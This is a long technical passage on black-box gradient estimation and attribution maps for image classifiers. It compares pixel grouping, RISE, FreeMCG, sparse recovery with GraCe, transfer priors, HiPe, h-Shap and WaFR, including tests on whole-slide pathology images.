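Estimates on the 7×7 grid have almost no variance, but for the rough gradient they are worse than estimates made without grouping pixels. Relative error is lowest at 256 dimensions, while cosine similarity is highest at 4,096. The best dimension differs between the two measures because noise makes the estimated gradient too long, which increases relative error but does not affect cosine similarity or a heatmap.

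If ρ = (m/d)ˢ, with s between 0 and 1, the cosine similarity is highest at about

m = n × s/(1 − s),

or at m = d if this value exceeds d. For the rough gradient, s is ½ and the best m is 5,000, which gives a cosine of 0.30. For the smooth gradient, s is ¼ and the best m is about 1,700, which gives 0.49. The best grid therefore becomes finer as the number of queries grows.

The advantage of grouping also shrinks as the user asks for more accuracy. For the rough gradient, reaching a cosine of 0.3 takes about 4,900 directions with the best grouping and 14,900 without grouping. Reaching 0.5 takes 37,600 with the best grouping and 50,200 without.

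These figures assume plain averaging. Orthogonal directions hardly helped with 150,528 unknowns, but they help a lot when m is close to n. If the function is linear and its outputs are exact, changing each of 5,000 groups once gives p exactly, and the cosine similarity is then √ρ, or 0.43 for the rough gradient and 0.65 for the smooth one.

### Checking how much of the gradient a grouping keeps

Two runs that use the same groups have a cosine similarity of about n/(n + m + 1), whatever the value of ρ. With 49 groups and 5,000 directions, this similarity is 0.99, but for the rough gradient each map has a similarity of only 0.13 to the true map. The square root of the similarity between runs now measures each map's similarity to p.

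A user can estimate ρ separately with few queries. For a Gaussian direction u over all d values, the squared slope (a·u)² averages |a|². For a Gaussian combination of the m patterns, each scaled to length 1, it averages |p|². The ratio of these two averages is ρ. With 200 directions of each kind, the standard error is about 14 per cent of ρ, regardless of image size. Few queries are enough because ρ is a single number, whereas a map needs one for every pixel. The step size must again balance curvature error against rounding error.

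### Superpixels

Superpixels group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so their boundaries tend to run along edges. Cai and Wunder object that classifiers rely on edges and contours, which superpixels split between regions. An explainer may then miss part of an edge or include irrelevant pixels on either side of it.

LIME's default fill makes this worse because it fills each hidden region with its own mean colour. Suppose a dark region with brightness 0.2 meets a bright region with brightness 0.8, and the classifier responds to the difference of 0.6. Filling either region leaves the difference unchanged, so both regions score zero, although the edge between them produces the whole output.

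With small additive noise, the same boundary can be useful. If the derivatives are +1 on one side of the edge and −1 on the other, two superpixels keep these values separate, while a grid cell that covers both sides equally averages them to zero.

The ranking also depends on how finely the algorithm divides the image. Suppose an object forms one superpixel with a score of 0.4, and a background region scores 0.15. If a finer segmentation splits the object into four equal parts and leaves the background whole, each part scores 0.1 on an additive classifier. The background now ranks first, although neither the image nor the classifier has changed. Dividing each score by the region's area avoids this problem, but it doesn't determine which segmentation is right.

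### Coarse grids and RISE

RISE makes its masks by enlarging small random grids with interpolation, so they don't depend on a segmentation. According to Cai and Wunder, this handles edges and contours of any shape without adding unknowns. RISE also shifts each enlarged grid randomly so that the cell boundaries don't always fall in the same places.

Perturbing groups of pixels blurs the explanation. On a 224×224 image, each cell of a 7×7 grid is 32 pixels wide. Neighbouring pixels are nearly always visible or hidden together, so their scores are nearly equal even after unlimited queries. In one of Cai and Wunder's examples, from a dataset of clothing images, integrated gradients and GEEX both highlighted the area at the bottom where a gap distinguishes trousers from a dress, but RISE's map did not.

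Coarse masks also change how the noise looks. Noise that is independent in every pixel looks like static, which viewers can recognise as noise. A RISE map is a weighted sum of smooth masks, so its noise forms smooth patches that can look like meaningful regions. A second run with new masks helps to distinguish noise from meaningful regions, because the patches of noise will usually appear in different places.

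### Smoothed noise in GEEX

On ImageNet, Cai and Wunder blur GEEX's noise using a 5×5 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels, then rescale it so that each value's noise keeps the same variance. They blur the noise to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, and also because, they say, changing neighbouring pixels together is more likely to remove a local pattern than changing each pixel independently.

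They acknowledge that blurring breaks the assumption of independent noise and call this a trade-off between "usefulness and correctness". Suppose a linear classifier has gradient a, and the blurred noise is u = Bz, where z is independent noise and B is the blur. The average of (a·u)u is then BBᵀa. Because the filter is symmetric, the estimate converges to the gradient blurred twice.

The blur helps if the gradient varies slowly over a few pixels. In that case, this filter reduces the relative variance by a factor of about 6, which raises the cosine similarity from 0.10 to about 0.23 with GEEX's 2,500 mirrored pairs on 268,203 values. If the gradient varies independently from pixel to pixel, the similarity stays at about 0.10, and even unlimited queries would raise it only to about 0.58.

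For correlated noise, the likelihood-ratio identity requires dividing by the noise's covariance matrix. Doing so would remove this bias, but it would also undo the reduction in variance, as it does for noise shaped to the data.

### Wavelets and learned decoders

A wavelet transform describes an image by coarse averages and by differences at successively finer scales. The simplest version, the Haar transform, turns each 2×2 block of pixels into one average and three differences. Applying the transform again to the averages gives the next coarser scale. Five rounds reduce each colour channel of a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid of averages, plus the differences from every round.

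With the usual scaling, the Haar transform only rotates the vector of pixel values, so perturbing all 150,528 coefficients independently gives the same relative error as perturbing all the pixels. The error falls only when some coefficients are left out. Keeping only the averages is the same as using a coarse grid, but wavelets also allow fine detail in one part of the image and coarse averages elsewhere. If the classifier relies on detail that the user left out, the map will not show it.

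Li and colleagues also tried smooth cosine waves, keeping only the lowest frequencies. Each wave extends over the whole image, so a small bright spot in the gradient becomes a wide blur with faint ripples around it.

A decoder is a more general way to turn a short vector into a full-size perturbation. Tu and colleagues use two kinds in AutoZOOM. One is a bilinear resizer, which enlarges a small grid in each colour channel. The other is the decoder half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They train the autoencoder in advance on unlabelled images, without querying the classifier.

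Both methods estimate the gradient with respect to the short vector. If J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, this gradient is Jᵀ∇f. Multiplying it by J gives a pixel map, JJᵀ∇f. When the columns of J are perpendicular and of length 1, this map is the projection p. Otherwise, it also exaggerates the patterns that the decoder weights most heavily.

If the classifier's gradient doesn't follow the patterns that an autoencoder has learned, ρ is low however good the reconstructions look. Tu and colleagues note that estimation errors at different reduced dimensions can't be compared directly. Each error measures the distance to a different target. Including the bias term 1 − ρ makes the errors comparable, since each then measures the distance to the full gradient.

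### Adding noise to one block at a time

To reduce the noise in the estimate, Zhang and colleagues instead pick a random rectangle, add independent noise to every value inside it, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. They divide each pixel's average by q, the probability that the rectangle covers that pixel, to correct for the queries that leave it unchanged. The method doesn't merge the pixels in a rectangle into one variable, so there are still d unknowns.

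Smaller blocks gave much better estimates. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient from backpropagation rose from 14.8 per cent when each block covered half of the image to 38.5 per cent when it covered a tenth.

The theorem behind the method compares variances at the same number of noisy samples per pixel. Adding noise to one block at a time makes each pixel's estimate less noisy, because only the other pixels in its block contribute noise to it. But if a block covers a tenth of the image, each pixel gets a sample in only one query out of ten, so keeping the number of samples per pixel fixed takes ten times as many queries as adding noise to the whole image.

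For a linear function with an evenly spread gradient and f(x) subtracted, the two effects cancel. A pixel receives about nq samples, and each has a variance of about q|a|². Dividing one by the other gives |a|²/n, the same as without blocks. Including the smaller terms, the relative error for randomly placed blocks is

(d + 2/q − 1)/n.

For a 224×224 colour image, reducing q from 1 to 0.1 raises the numerator from 150,529 to 150,547. When the total number of queries is the same, the gain disappears.

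The number of queries behind the 38.5 per cent is unclear. For their saliency maps, Zhang and colleagues list 1,000 copies and 3×3 blocks in the appendix, but don't say whether this means 1,000 copies for each block or for all nine together. They give no number for the test of block sizes. The linear formula can still show which arrangement fits the results better. The table uses about 1,700 samples per pixel, a number chosen to match the result for the largest blocks.

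| Share of image in a block | Measured cosine | Predicted, same samples per pixel | Total queries this would take | Predicted, same total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 3,400 | 14.8% |
| 40% | 17.5% | 16.5% | 4,200 | 14.8% |
| 30% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 5,600 | 14.8% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 8,400 | 14.8% |
| 10% | 38.5% | 31.7% | 16,900 | 14.8% |

A fixed number of samples per pixel explains most of the rise, which suggests that the smaller blocks used more queries in total. But it doesn't prove this, because smaller blocks also reduce the smoothing bias. When only a tenth of the image is noisy, the classifier's input is closer to the original, so the average gradient should be closer to the plain gradient. This would be an advantage even at equal queries, especially with noise as strong as in this test. Repeating the test with a fixed total number of queries would separate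 the two explanations.

The calculation leaves out the noise that the score adds to the one-point estimate, and smaller blocks do not reduce this noise. With the same total number of queries, perturbing blocks that each cover a tenth of the image makes this part of the variance ten times larger than perturbing the whole image at once.

Blocks do change where the noise appears. Suppose the whole gradient lies in one of ten fixed blocks. For a linear function with f(x) subtracted, the other nine blocks get scores of exactly zero, but the noise variance in the block containing the gradient is ten times what it would be without blocks. The background looks much cleaner, but the pixels that matter are harder to tell apart.

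### FreeMCG

Another way to reduce the number of directions is to allow only changes that lead to plausible images. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with FreeMCG. This method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones this way. It also borrows from the ensemble Kalman filter, which uses covariances within a collection of samples in place of derivatives.

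FreeMCG computes an attribution map as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image several times, at different strengths.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise from each copy in a single step. This produces plausible variants of the original image.
3. Query the classifier on each variant.
4. Compute the covariance between each pixel value and the classifier's outputs across the variants, and combine the outputs so that they measure the log-probability of the chosen class.

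If the variants stay close together, the result is approximately C∇log p, where C is the covariance matrix of the variants and p is the class probability. Multiplying by C strengthens directions in which the variants differ a lot and suppresses those in which they hardly differ. A gradient estimate from independent noise is the special case in which C is a multiple of the identity matrix.

According to the supplement to *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, the maps use 100 variants at each of seven noise levels, or 700 in all. The images have 256×256 pixels with three color values each, or 196,608 values. Without prior knowledge, an estimate from 700 queries could reach an average cosine similarity of at most 0.06 with the gradient. FreeMCG can exceed this only if the diffusion model's variants differ in directions that affect the classifier's output.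 The user also has to run the diffusion model 700 times, which takes a good deal of computation but no classifier queries.

Kim and colleagues tested the maps by removing pixels in order of attribution and filling the gaps using neighbouring pixels and some added noise. On ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy fell faster with FreeMCG than with the plain gradient, integrated gradients or the gradient multiplied by the input, although all three use exact gradients. RISE, SHAP and HSIC did even better on this test. Kim and colleagues consider this natural, because those methods also work by removing parts of the image.

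FreeMCG's maps changed least when the input changed slightly. Its average sensitivity was 0.40, compared with 0.68 for RISE, 1.09 for the plain gradient and 9.11 for SHAP. This stability is useful, but it may come partly from the diffusion model, which tends to remove small changes along with the noise.

They also used the estimates to change images towards another class. The changed images reached the new class 42 per cent of the time with 10 variants and 46 per cent with 100, and using 200 gave no further improvement. This test measured the success of a search, so it does not show that 100 variants are enough for an accurate map.

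The main objection to FreeMCG is that its maps reflect the diffusion model as well as the classifier. Suppose a classifier uses only the cow in a picture, but the diffusion model was trained on many photographs of cows on grass. If the cow and the grass change by equal amounts across the diffusion model's variants, with a correlation of 0.8, the grass still receives 0.8 times the cow's score. If a small label in the corner is identical in every variant, it scores zero even if the classifier depends on it.

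Kim and colleagues avoid text-guided diffusion models because the guidance could bring the model's own biases into the explanation. But an unguided model still determines C. Running FreeMCG on the same variants with a different classifier, or with the outputs shuffled among the variants, would show how much of a map comes from the diffusion model alone.

The restriction can also be useful. Following an exact gradient often produces changes that alter the prediction but are invisible to a person, and Kim and colleagues regard these as poor explanations. A user who wants to know which realistic changes would affect the score may therefore prefer C∇log p to the gradient. The changes that the diffusion model leaves out are a greater concern when checking whether the classifier relies on something unexpected.

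### Small evidence inside a large region

Grouping pixels makes it impossible to locate evidence much smaller than a group. Suppose a classifier relies on a 4×4-pixel mark in a 224×224 greyscale image, with a derivative of 1 for each of the mark's 16 pixels and 0 elsewhere. In a 7×7 grid, the cell that contains the mark has 1,024 pixels, and the estimate gives each of them 16/1,024, or 1/64. A classifier whose derivative is 1/64 throughout that cell and 0 elsewhere would respond identically to every grouped perturbation, so more queries could not distinguish the two classifiers.

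The cell's score can still be accurate. A user can say that the cell matters to the classifier, but not that the mark does. If some pixels in the cell raise the classifier's output and others lower it by the same amount, the cell's score is zero, and the user can't even say that the cell matters.

Larger images make this worse if the number of cells stays the same. On a 1024×1024 image, each cell of a 7×7 grid contains about 21,000 pixels. A 64×64 grid reduces this to 256 pixels per cell, but measuring every cell once takes at least 4,097 queries. To find a mark inside one cell, the user has to divide that cell further and query the classifier again.

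## Using sparsity, prior knowledge and coarse-to-fine search

A user can find a small mark without measuring every cell by dividing only the cells that matter to the classifier. This works if the evidence sits in a few places. When an assumption of this kind is correct, it can raise the average cosine similarity well above the √(n/d) limit, but a wrong one can produce a clean, repeatable map that misidentifies the evidence.

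### Recovering a sparse gradient

A gradient is sparse if only s of its d derivatives differ from zero, with s much smaller than d. The user doesn't need to know which ones. When n is smaller than d, many gradients match the measured slopes, and the least-squares fit picks the shortest, which usually spreads the effect over every input. ℓ1-penalised regression, also called the lasso, instead minimises

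(1/2n) × the sum of (yⱼ − g·uⱼ)² + λ × the sum of |gᵢ|,

where yⱼ is the measured slope along direction uⱼ and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With two inputs and the single measurement 2g₁ + g₂ = 2, the shortest solution is (0.8, 0.4), while the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (1, 0). The ℓ1 penalty on this sum favours solutions with many exact zeros, so it recovers the true gradient if that gradient has many zeros and there are enough measurements.

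With Gaussian directions, a linear function and exact outputs, a standard bound says that about

2s ln(d/s) + 1.25s

directions are enough to recover all d derivatives exactly, with high probability. The table applies it to a 224×224 colour image, where d is 150,528.

| Inputs that matter, s | Share of all inputs | Directions that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07% | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 11,300 |
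| 10,000 | 6.6% | 66,700 |

If only 100 inputs matter, sparse recovery finds the exact gradient from 1,600 queries, which take 16 seconds at 100 queries a second. Plain averaging over the same 1,600 directions gives an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.10 to the true gradient. Once about a quarter of the inputs matter, the bound on the queries needed for sparse recovery exceeds d, the number of inputs, and testing each input separately takes fewer queries.

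Real gradients are at best approximately sparse. *Gradient Compressed Sensing* (Qiu and Tong, 2024) allows for this by requiring only that the s largest derivatives hold at least a share ρ of the gradient's squared length. Even perfect recovery of those s derivatives then guarantees a cosine similarity of only √ρ with the full gradient. If the derivatives follow a normal distribution, the largest 1 per cent hold 8 per cent of the squared length, which gives a cosine of 0.29. Capturing half of the squared length takes 12 per cent of the derivatives, or about 18,600 values, and the rest act as noise in the measurements. The resulting map still looks clean because the penalty sets most of the small derivatives to exactly zero.

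A user can test the assumption by setting aside 200 of the directions, fitting the gradient to the others, and using the fit to predict the slopes along those 200. For Gaussian directions and a linear function, the squared prediction error averages |a − g|², where a is the true gradient and g is the fitted one, and the squared slope averages |a|². Dividing the first average by the second estimates the map's relative squared error. If the ratio is close to 1, the map predicts the slopes no better than a map of all zeros.

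### GraCe

Qiu and Tong's method, GraCe, reduces the order of growth from s·log(d/s) to s·log log(d/s) by choosing each query based on the results of earlier ones. In a simple case, one important input in a group has a derivative of 3 and the rest have derivatives of zero. Adding ε to every value in the group changes the score by 3ε. Adding ε to the first value, 2ε to the second and so on changes the score by 3ε times the position of the important input. If that input is seventh, the second change is 21ε, and dividing it by the first gives 7. Two queries, plus the one on the original image, are therefore enough to find the important input in a group of any size.

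Other non-zero derivatives in the group disturb this ratio, so GraCe narrows the search gradually:

1. Split the inputs at random into groups, few enough to save queries but small enough that most contain at most one large derivative.
2. Divide each group at random into numbered blocks, and give every value a random sign.
3. Query the model with each value in the group changed by ε in the direction of its sign, and again with each change multiplied by its block's number. The ratio of the two score changes, rounded to a whole number, identifies a block.
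4. Keep that block, divide it into new blocks, and repeat until at most two values remain.
5. Run the procedure again with new random groups, then measure every surviving candidate with one forward difference.

Each round discards most of the inputs that disturb the ratio, so the next ratio is more accurate and can distinguish more blocks. Qiu and Tong recommend raising the number of blocks to the power 3/2 each time. With 100 groups of about 1,500 values each, using 10, 31 and then 172 blocks would narrow each group to about 151 values, then 5, then 1. This takes six queries per group, so one pass over all the groups uses about 700 queries, including the final forward differences. But if 100 important values fall at random into the 100 groups, only about 37 of them have a group to themselves, so the user needs smaller groups or several passes.

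The improvement in the order of growth is also smaller than it looks at this size. For d/s = 1,505, the natural logarithm is 7.3 and its logarithm is 2.0, a ratio of less than four, so the constants decide which method needs fewer queries. The proof requires the important derivative to be about 135 times as large as the combined length of all the others in its group. If each of 1,505 other derivatives were a thousandth as large as the important one, the ratio would be only 26. The older algorithm on which GraCe builds required a ratio of about 579,000. Worst-case constants like these tend to overstate what a method needs in practice.

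Qiu and Tong compared GraCe with 12 other methods for minimising functions. GraCe scored best on two artificial functions with 10,000 inputs and on a practical task with 13,225. The practical task is more informative about images because nobody designed it to be sparse. Lower scores are better, and GraCe scored 0.32 on this task, compared with 0.34 for a lasso-based method and 0.41 for a method that assumes no sparsity. Two other sparse methods, ZORO and ZO-BCD, scored 1.00 on it, although each had done very well on at least one of the artificial functions. The scores measure how well each method minimised the function rather than how accurately it estimated the gradient.

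*ProxySPEX* (2025) makes a related assumption about language models, namely that only a few interactions between parts of the input matter.

### Are image gradients sparse?

Raw gradient maps look speckled, which suggests that a classifier's derivatives spread over much of the image. In the one measurement of grouped pixels, Li and colleagues found a quarter of the gradient's squared length in a smooth subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions, which is also far from sparse. But they fixed their patterns in advance, whereas a sparse method can choose the best patterns for each image.

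Those patterns can span more than one pixel. A patch with nearly equal derivatives takes many non-zero pixels to describe but only a few Haar wavelets. Gaussian directions work equally well for any orthogonal set of patterns, so a user can fit both pixels and wavelets to the same queries and keep whichever predicts the held-out slopes better.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) tests wavelets on a coarser problem. WaFR (Wavelet Find-and-Refine) divides a 224×224 image into a 16×16 grid of patches, hides random combinations of them, and fits the 256 patch effects by ℓ1-penalised regression. The fit can use single patches, Haar wavelets over the grid, or both. With wavelets added, 51 masks on one ImageNet classifier and 46 on another gave insertion scores as good as 127 masks without them. At 127 masks, adding wavelets also raised the rank correlation between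 repeated runs from 0.44 to 0.53 on one classifier and from 0.45 to 0.52 on the other.

A control experiment weakens this evidence for spatial sparsity. Danese and colleagues shuffled the patches inside the wavelets, so that each wavelet combined patches from all over the image. The shuffled wavelets needed 62 and 64 masks to match the 127, and they kept about two thirds of the improvement in the insertion score. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on neighbouring patches having similar effects. It may come from the constant pattern and the broad averages, which let the regression include many small effects at a low penalty.

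These are also effects of hiding patches, not derivatives with respect to pixels. They support using wavelets for a map of 256 patches, but they don't show that 1,600 directions would recover a gradient with 150,528 values.

### Borrowing the gradient of a related model

Someone who can't backpropagate through a classifier can often backpropagate through a related model, such as a public network trained on the same classes. Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, worked out how to combine the related model's gradient with queries to the classifier under examination. Let v be the related model's gradient, scaled to length 1, and let α be its cosine similarity to the classifier's gradient. Let β be the cosine similarity between the classifier's gradient and an estimate of it from n random directions. β is about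 √(n/(d + n − 1)).

After scaling the random estimate to length 1 as well, the user adds μ times v and 1 − μ times the estimate. The best weight is

μ = α(1 − β²)/[α(1 − β²) + (1 − α²)β].

The weight on v grows with α and shrinks as the number of queries rises. Because the errors of v and of the random estimate are unrelated, the squared cosine similarity of the best mix is about

(α² + β² − 2α²β²)/(1 − α²β²).

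For a 224×224 colour image and 5,000 directions, β is 0.18. The table shows what the mix gains for three values of α.

| Similarity of the related model's gradient, α | Best weight μ | Similarity of the mix to the true gradient | Directions needed to match it without v | Similarity of the mix to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 6,500 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 19,900 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 89,700 | 0.98 |

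A related model with an α of 0.3 improves the estimate as much as about 15,000 extra queries would, but the last column shows that the mix then mostly reflects the related model. Its cosine similarity is 0.88 to the related model's gradient and only 0.34 to the gradient it is supposed to estimate. Repeating the run would not reveal this, because every run contains the same v, so two such maps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.78 even though each is far from the true gradient.

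The other version of the method steers the sampling itself. It draws each direction as

u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·w,

where w is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to v. Dong and colleagues also derive the best λ. For 5,000 directions on this image, it reaches 1 as soon as α is 0.25 or more. At that point their algorithm skips the 5,000 queries and returns v. This makes sense for someone who needs a useful search direction at the lowest cost. As an explanation it can hide exactly what the user wants to know. If the examined classifier relies on a label in the corner of the image and the related model ignores it, the returned map doesn't show the label at all.

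Measuring how similar the two gradients are takes few queries. Comparing one query at x + σv with f(x) gives the slope along v, which is α|a|. The length |a| can be estimated from the average squared slope along random directions, as in the earlier check of a grouping. With 50 directions, this estimate of |a| has a typical error of about 10 per cent. If α is small, v describes the examined classifier poorly.

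A user can also keep the estimate unbiased by treating v as a control variate. The slope along v gives one component of the gradient exactly, so random directions need only estimate the rest. The relative error is about (1 − α²)(d + 1)/n. This saves only 9 per cent of the queries when α is 0.3, and 81 per cent when α is 0.9. Most of the gain in the table therefore comes from accepting the related model's errors in the estimate.

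Dong and colleagues also use the similarity of neighbouring pixels in the same framework. They draw the random part on a small grid and enlarge it, which groups pixels as described earlier and introduces the same bias. The best λ then also depends on what fraction of the gradient's squared length the grid can represent, which they estimate from queries in much the same way as α.

### HiPe and h-Shap

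Coarse-to-fine methods hide large regions first, then subdivide only those whose removal changes the model's output. This assumes that a region contains nothing important if hiding it has little effect. If that is true and the evidence is compact, doubling an image's width and height adds one more round of subdivision instead of quadrupling the number of regions to test.

*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) presents Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), which starts with large overlapping squares. For a 224×224 image, it uses 49 squares, each 56 pixels wide. HiPe replaces one square at a time with its average colour and queries the classifier. If the score falls, HiPe adds the drop to a saliency map at that square. It then halves the size of the squares and continues only where the map reaches the midpoint between its lowest and highest values. The squares can be as small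 as 4×4 pixels.

HiPe uses no random numbers, so repeated runs on the same image give the same map if the classifier's outputs don't vary. Cooper and colleagues reported that its maps were as good as or better than those of earlier black-box methods and were computed more than 20 times faster. Much of the speed comes from the midpoint rule, because one very strong region raises the threshold and excludes most of the others. The rule can also stop HiPe from refining regions that contain real evidence, such as one that scores 4 when the map ranges from 0 to 10.

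*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduces h-Shap, which uses Shapley values instead of single removals. h-Shap divides the image into four quadrants. Four quadrants have only 16 combinations of visible and hidden, so 16 queries give the exact Shapley values without sampling. h-Shap keeps the quadrants whose value exceeds a threshold, divides each into four, and repeats the calculation inside it with the rest of the image hidden. Every pixel in the regions that remain at the end gets the same score.

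If k of the smallest regions matter, h-Shap needs at most 16k·log₄(N) queries, where N is the number of pixels. For one relevant pixel in a 1024×1024 image, the limit is 160 queries. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the result agrees with the exact Shapley values if an image is positive whenever at least one part of it is, an assumption from multiple-instance learning. For example, a blood smear counts as infected if a single cell is. A classifier that responds only when two distant parts are both present does not fit this assumption.

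### WaFR on large images

For images larger than the classifier's usual input, WaFR searches before it fits the regression:

1. Query the original image, then hide each of 16 squares in a 4×4 grid in turn.
2. Keep every square whose removal changes the score by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level, whether the score falls or rises.
3. Divide each of these squares into four and hide each new square in turn.
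4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the squares are at most 8 pixels wide or the budget of 2,048 queries runs out.
5. Hide 127 random combinations of patches in a 16×16 grid and use the regression to rank the pixels that the search left unresolved.

WaFR hides a square by replacing it with the matching part of a coarse version of the image, in which each cell of a 16×16 grid is filled with its average colour. This removes texture and fine detail but keeps broad colour. On one set of industrial photographs, the search took an average of 98 queries with this method, compared with 143 when squares were filled with grey. However, a classifier that relies on broad colour may hardly react to the replacement, and the search would then miss the evidence.

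If the search divides at most k squares at each level, it needs at most

17 + 4k × (number of levels)

queries, plus 127 for the regression. An image 8,192 pixels wide takes eight levels. With k = 1 the total is 176 queries, whereas hiding every 8-pixel square once would take more than a million.

Danese and colleagues checked this on artificial scenes that contain other patterns and one checkerboard target 16 to 256 pixels wide. WaFR used an average of 168 queries for images 256 pixels wide and between about 188 and 222 for images 8,192 pixels wide. Each doubling of the width added 4.7 queries. A doubling adds one level to the search, and each square divided takes four queries, so the search was dividing little more than one square per level.

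They also gave other methods about as many queries as WaFR. The table shows how often the highest-ranked pixel fell inside the target. "Occlusion" hides one square at a time on a regular grid.

| Image width in pixels | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaFR | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 100% |
| RISE | 98% | 82% | 73% | 51% | 25% |
| HiPe | 99.9% | 55% | 50% | 31% | 3.6% |
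| LIME | 35% | 42% | 47% | 46% | 49% |
| Occlusion | 47% | 27% | 24% | 12% | 1% |

Sampling noise only partly explains these failures. Occlusion has no sampling noise, but it has to use larger squares as the image grows. RISE draws its masks on a 7×7 grid, so at 8,192 pixels each cell is about 1,170 pixels wide, many times wider than the target. On real images 2,048 pixels wide, going from 512 to 2,048 queries hardly improved the localisation of RISE, KernelSHAP or HSIC. If variance had been the main problem, four times as many queries should have helped noticeably.

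HiPe can reach small squares but ran out of queries before it did. Without a query limit, it typically used three to five times as many queries as WaFR on real images and still placed its top pixel on the evidence less often. LIME doesn't get worse with size, perhaps because its superpixels follow differences in colour and can separate a checkerboard from its background.

The artificial scenes suit WaFR because each contains a single compact target, whereas real defects and tumours are less regular. In photographs of industrial parts, the pixel WaFR ranked highest fell on the defect in 79 to 86 per cent of images, depending on image width. In sections of lymph-node tissue up to 8,192 pixels wide, it fell on the tumour in 52 to 64 per cent. On these tissue sections, Sobol attribution was better than WaFR at ranking tumour pixels above nearby healthy ones.

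### Whole-slide pathology images

The largest test used complete microscope slides of lymph nodes, each with 1 billion to 5.5 billion pixels. The classifier divides a slide into patches 224 pixels wide, extracts features from each patch and combines them into one tumour score. WaFR's search stops at single patches, so its maps of these slides are coarser than those of smaller images. The search needed a median of 176 queries.

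Danese and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch ranks above a randomly chosen nearby patch without tumour. A random map scores about 0.5.

| Method | Needs the model's internals | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | 0.994 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.993 |
| WaFR | No | 0.949 |
| h-Shap | No | 0.922 |
| HSIC | No | 0.797 |
| RISE | No | 0.608 |

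h-Shap completed only 31 of the 45 slides within its limits. On a smaller set of 20 slides, HiPe ran with no fixed limit and used a median of 88,997 queries. On the ten of those slides with tumours, HiPe scored 0.870 and WaFR scored 0.947.

Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients, localises tumours better than any of the black-box methods, and so does the plain gradient, which takes one backward pass. Access to gradients doesn't guarantee a good map, though. Integrated gradients scored only 0.39 on the ten slides where Danese and colleagues ran it.

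The number of queries also understates the computing time for someone who can only query the classifier. In these tests, the program stored and reused the features of unchanged patches, which gives the same outputs as rerunning the whole classifier but requires access to its parts. With stored features, WaFR took about a second per slide, after about 37 seconds of preparation. Without them, it took a median of 16 minutes.

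### Redundant, interacting and diffuse evidence

Suppose that a classifier outputs 1 if an image contains at least one of two identical marks, A and B, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, hiding only one leaves the output at 1. A search that hides one region at a time would therefore assign no importance to either mark, although hiding both would reduce the output to 0.

If both marks lie in the same large square, the search detects the effect of hiding that square but no longer detects it once the marks are in separate smaller squares. WaFR's relative threshold can make this mistake worse. If hiding a background patch changes the score by 0.01 and hiding any other patch at that level doesn't change it, the background patch has the largest effect, so WaFR refines it.

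Now suppose the classifier needs both marks. Hiding either one reduces the output to 0, so the same search finds both. h-Shap, by contrast, has difficulty with this case. Its first step gives the quadrants containing A and B a Shapley value of ½ each, so it searches inside both. But while it searches one quadrant, it hides the rest of the image, including the other mark, so the output stays at 0.

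| Test | Either mark is enough | Both marks are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Hide mark A, with everything else visible (HiPe and WaFR's search) | Output changes by 0 | Output changes by 1 |
| Shapley value of mark A | ½ | ½ |
| Show mark A, with everything else hidden (h-Shap's later steps) | Output changes by 1 | Output changes by 0 |

The same difference matters when a single target lies across the corner where four squares meet. When Danese and colleagues gradually moved a target onto such a corner, h-Shap's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.52, hardly better than chance, while WaFR's stayed at 0.90 or above. Showing only a quarter of the target often failed to raise the score, even though hiding a quarter was enough to lower it.

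Every method tested had trouble with redundant copies of the target. In scenes with two or four copies, WaFR, h-Shap, occlusion and RISE each found between 29 and 70 per cent of them.

The search needs more queries when the evidence is diffuse. For an additive classifier and images 1,024 pixels wide, WaFR used 178 queries with one target and 585 with 16, and still found at least 95 per cent of the targets. If every square matters, the search has to divide all of them, and the number of queries again grows in proportion to the number of regions. For an image 8,192 pixels wide, the full search would take about 1.4 million queries, a third more than hiding every 8-pixel square once. WaFR's query budget stops the search long before it reaches the smallest squares.

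The search can miss weak but widespread evidence even when it has queries to spare. If hiding one square lowers the score by 1 and hiding each of the other 15 lowers it by 0.2, the 15 squares together contribute three times as much as the first. But each of the 15 falls below WaFR's threshold of a quarter of the largest change, so the search follows only the first. On ordinary 224×224 photographs, where an object often fills much of the image, the search gave worse deletion and insertion scores than the regression alone, so WaFR doesn't search images of that size.

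Testing each region twice, once hidden alone and once shown alone, could guard against the two-mark examples, but it misses some other rules. Suppose the classifier needs A or B, and also C or D. Its output stays at 1 when any one mark is hidden and at 0 when only one is shown, so neither test finds anything. Random masks do detect this rule. If a coin toss decides whether each mark is visible, the output averages 0.75 when A is visible and 0.375 when it is hidden. WaFR's 127 random masks can detect such effects, but only on their 16×16 grid, and a finer grid would need more masks to keep the noise down.
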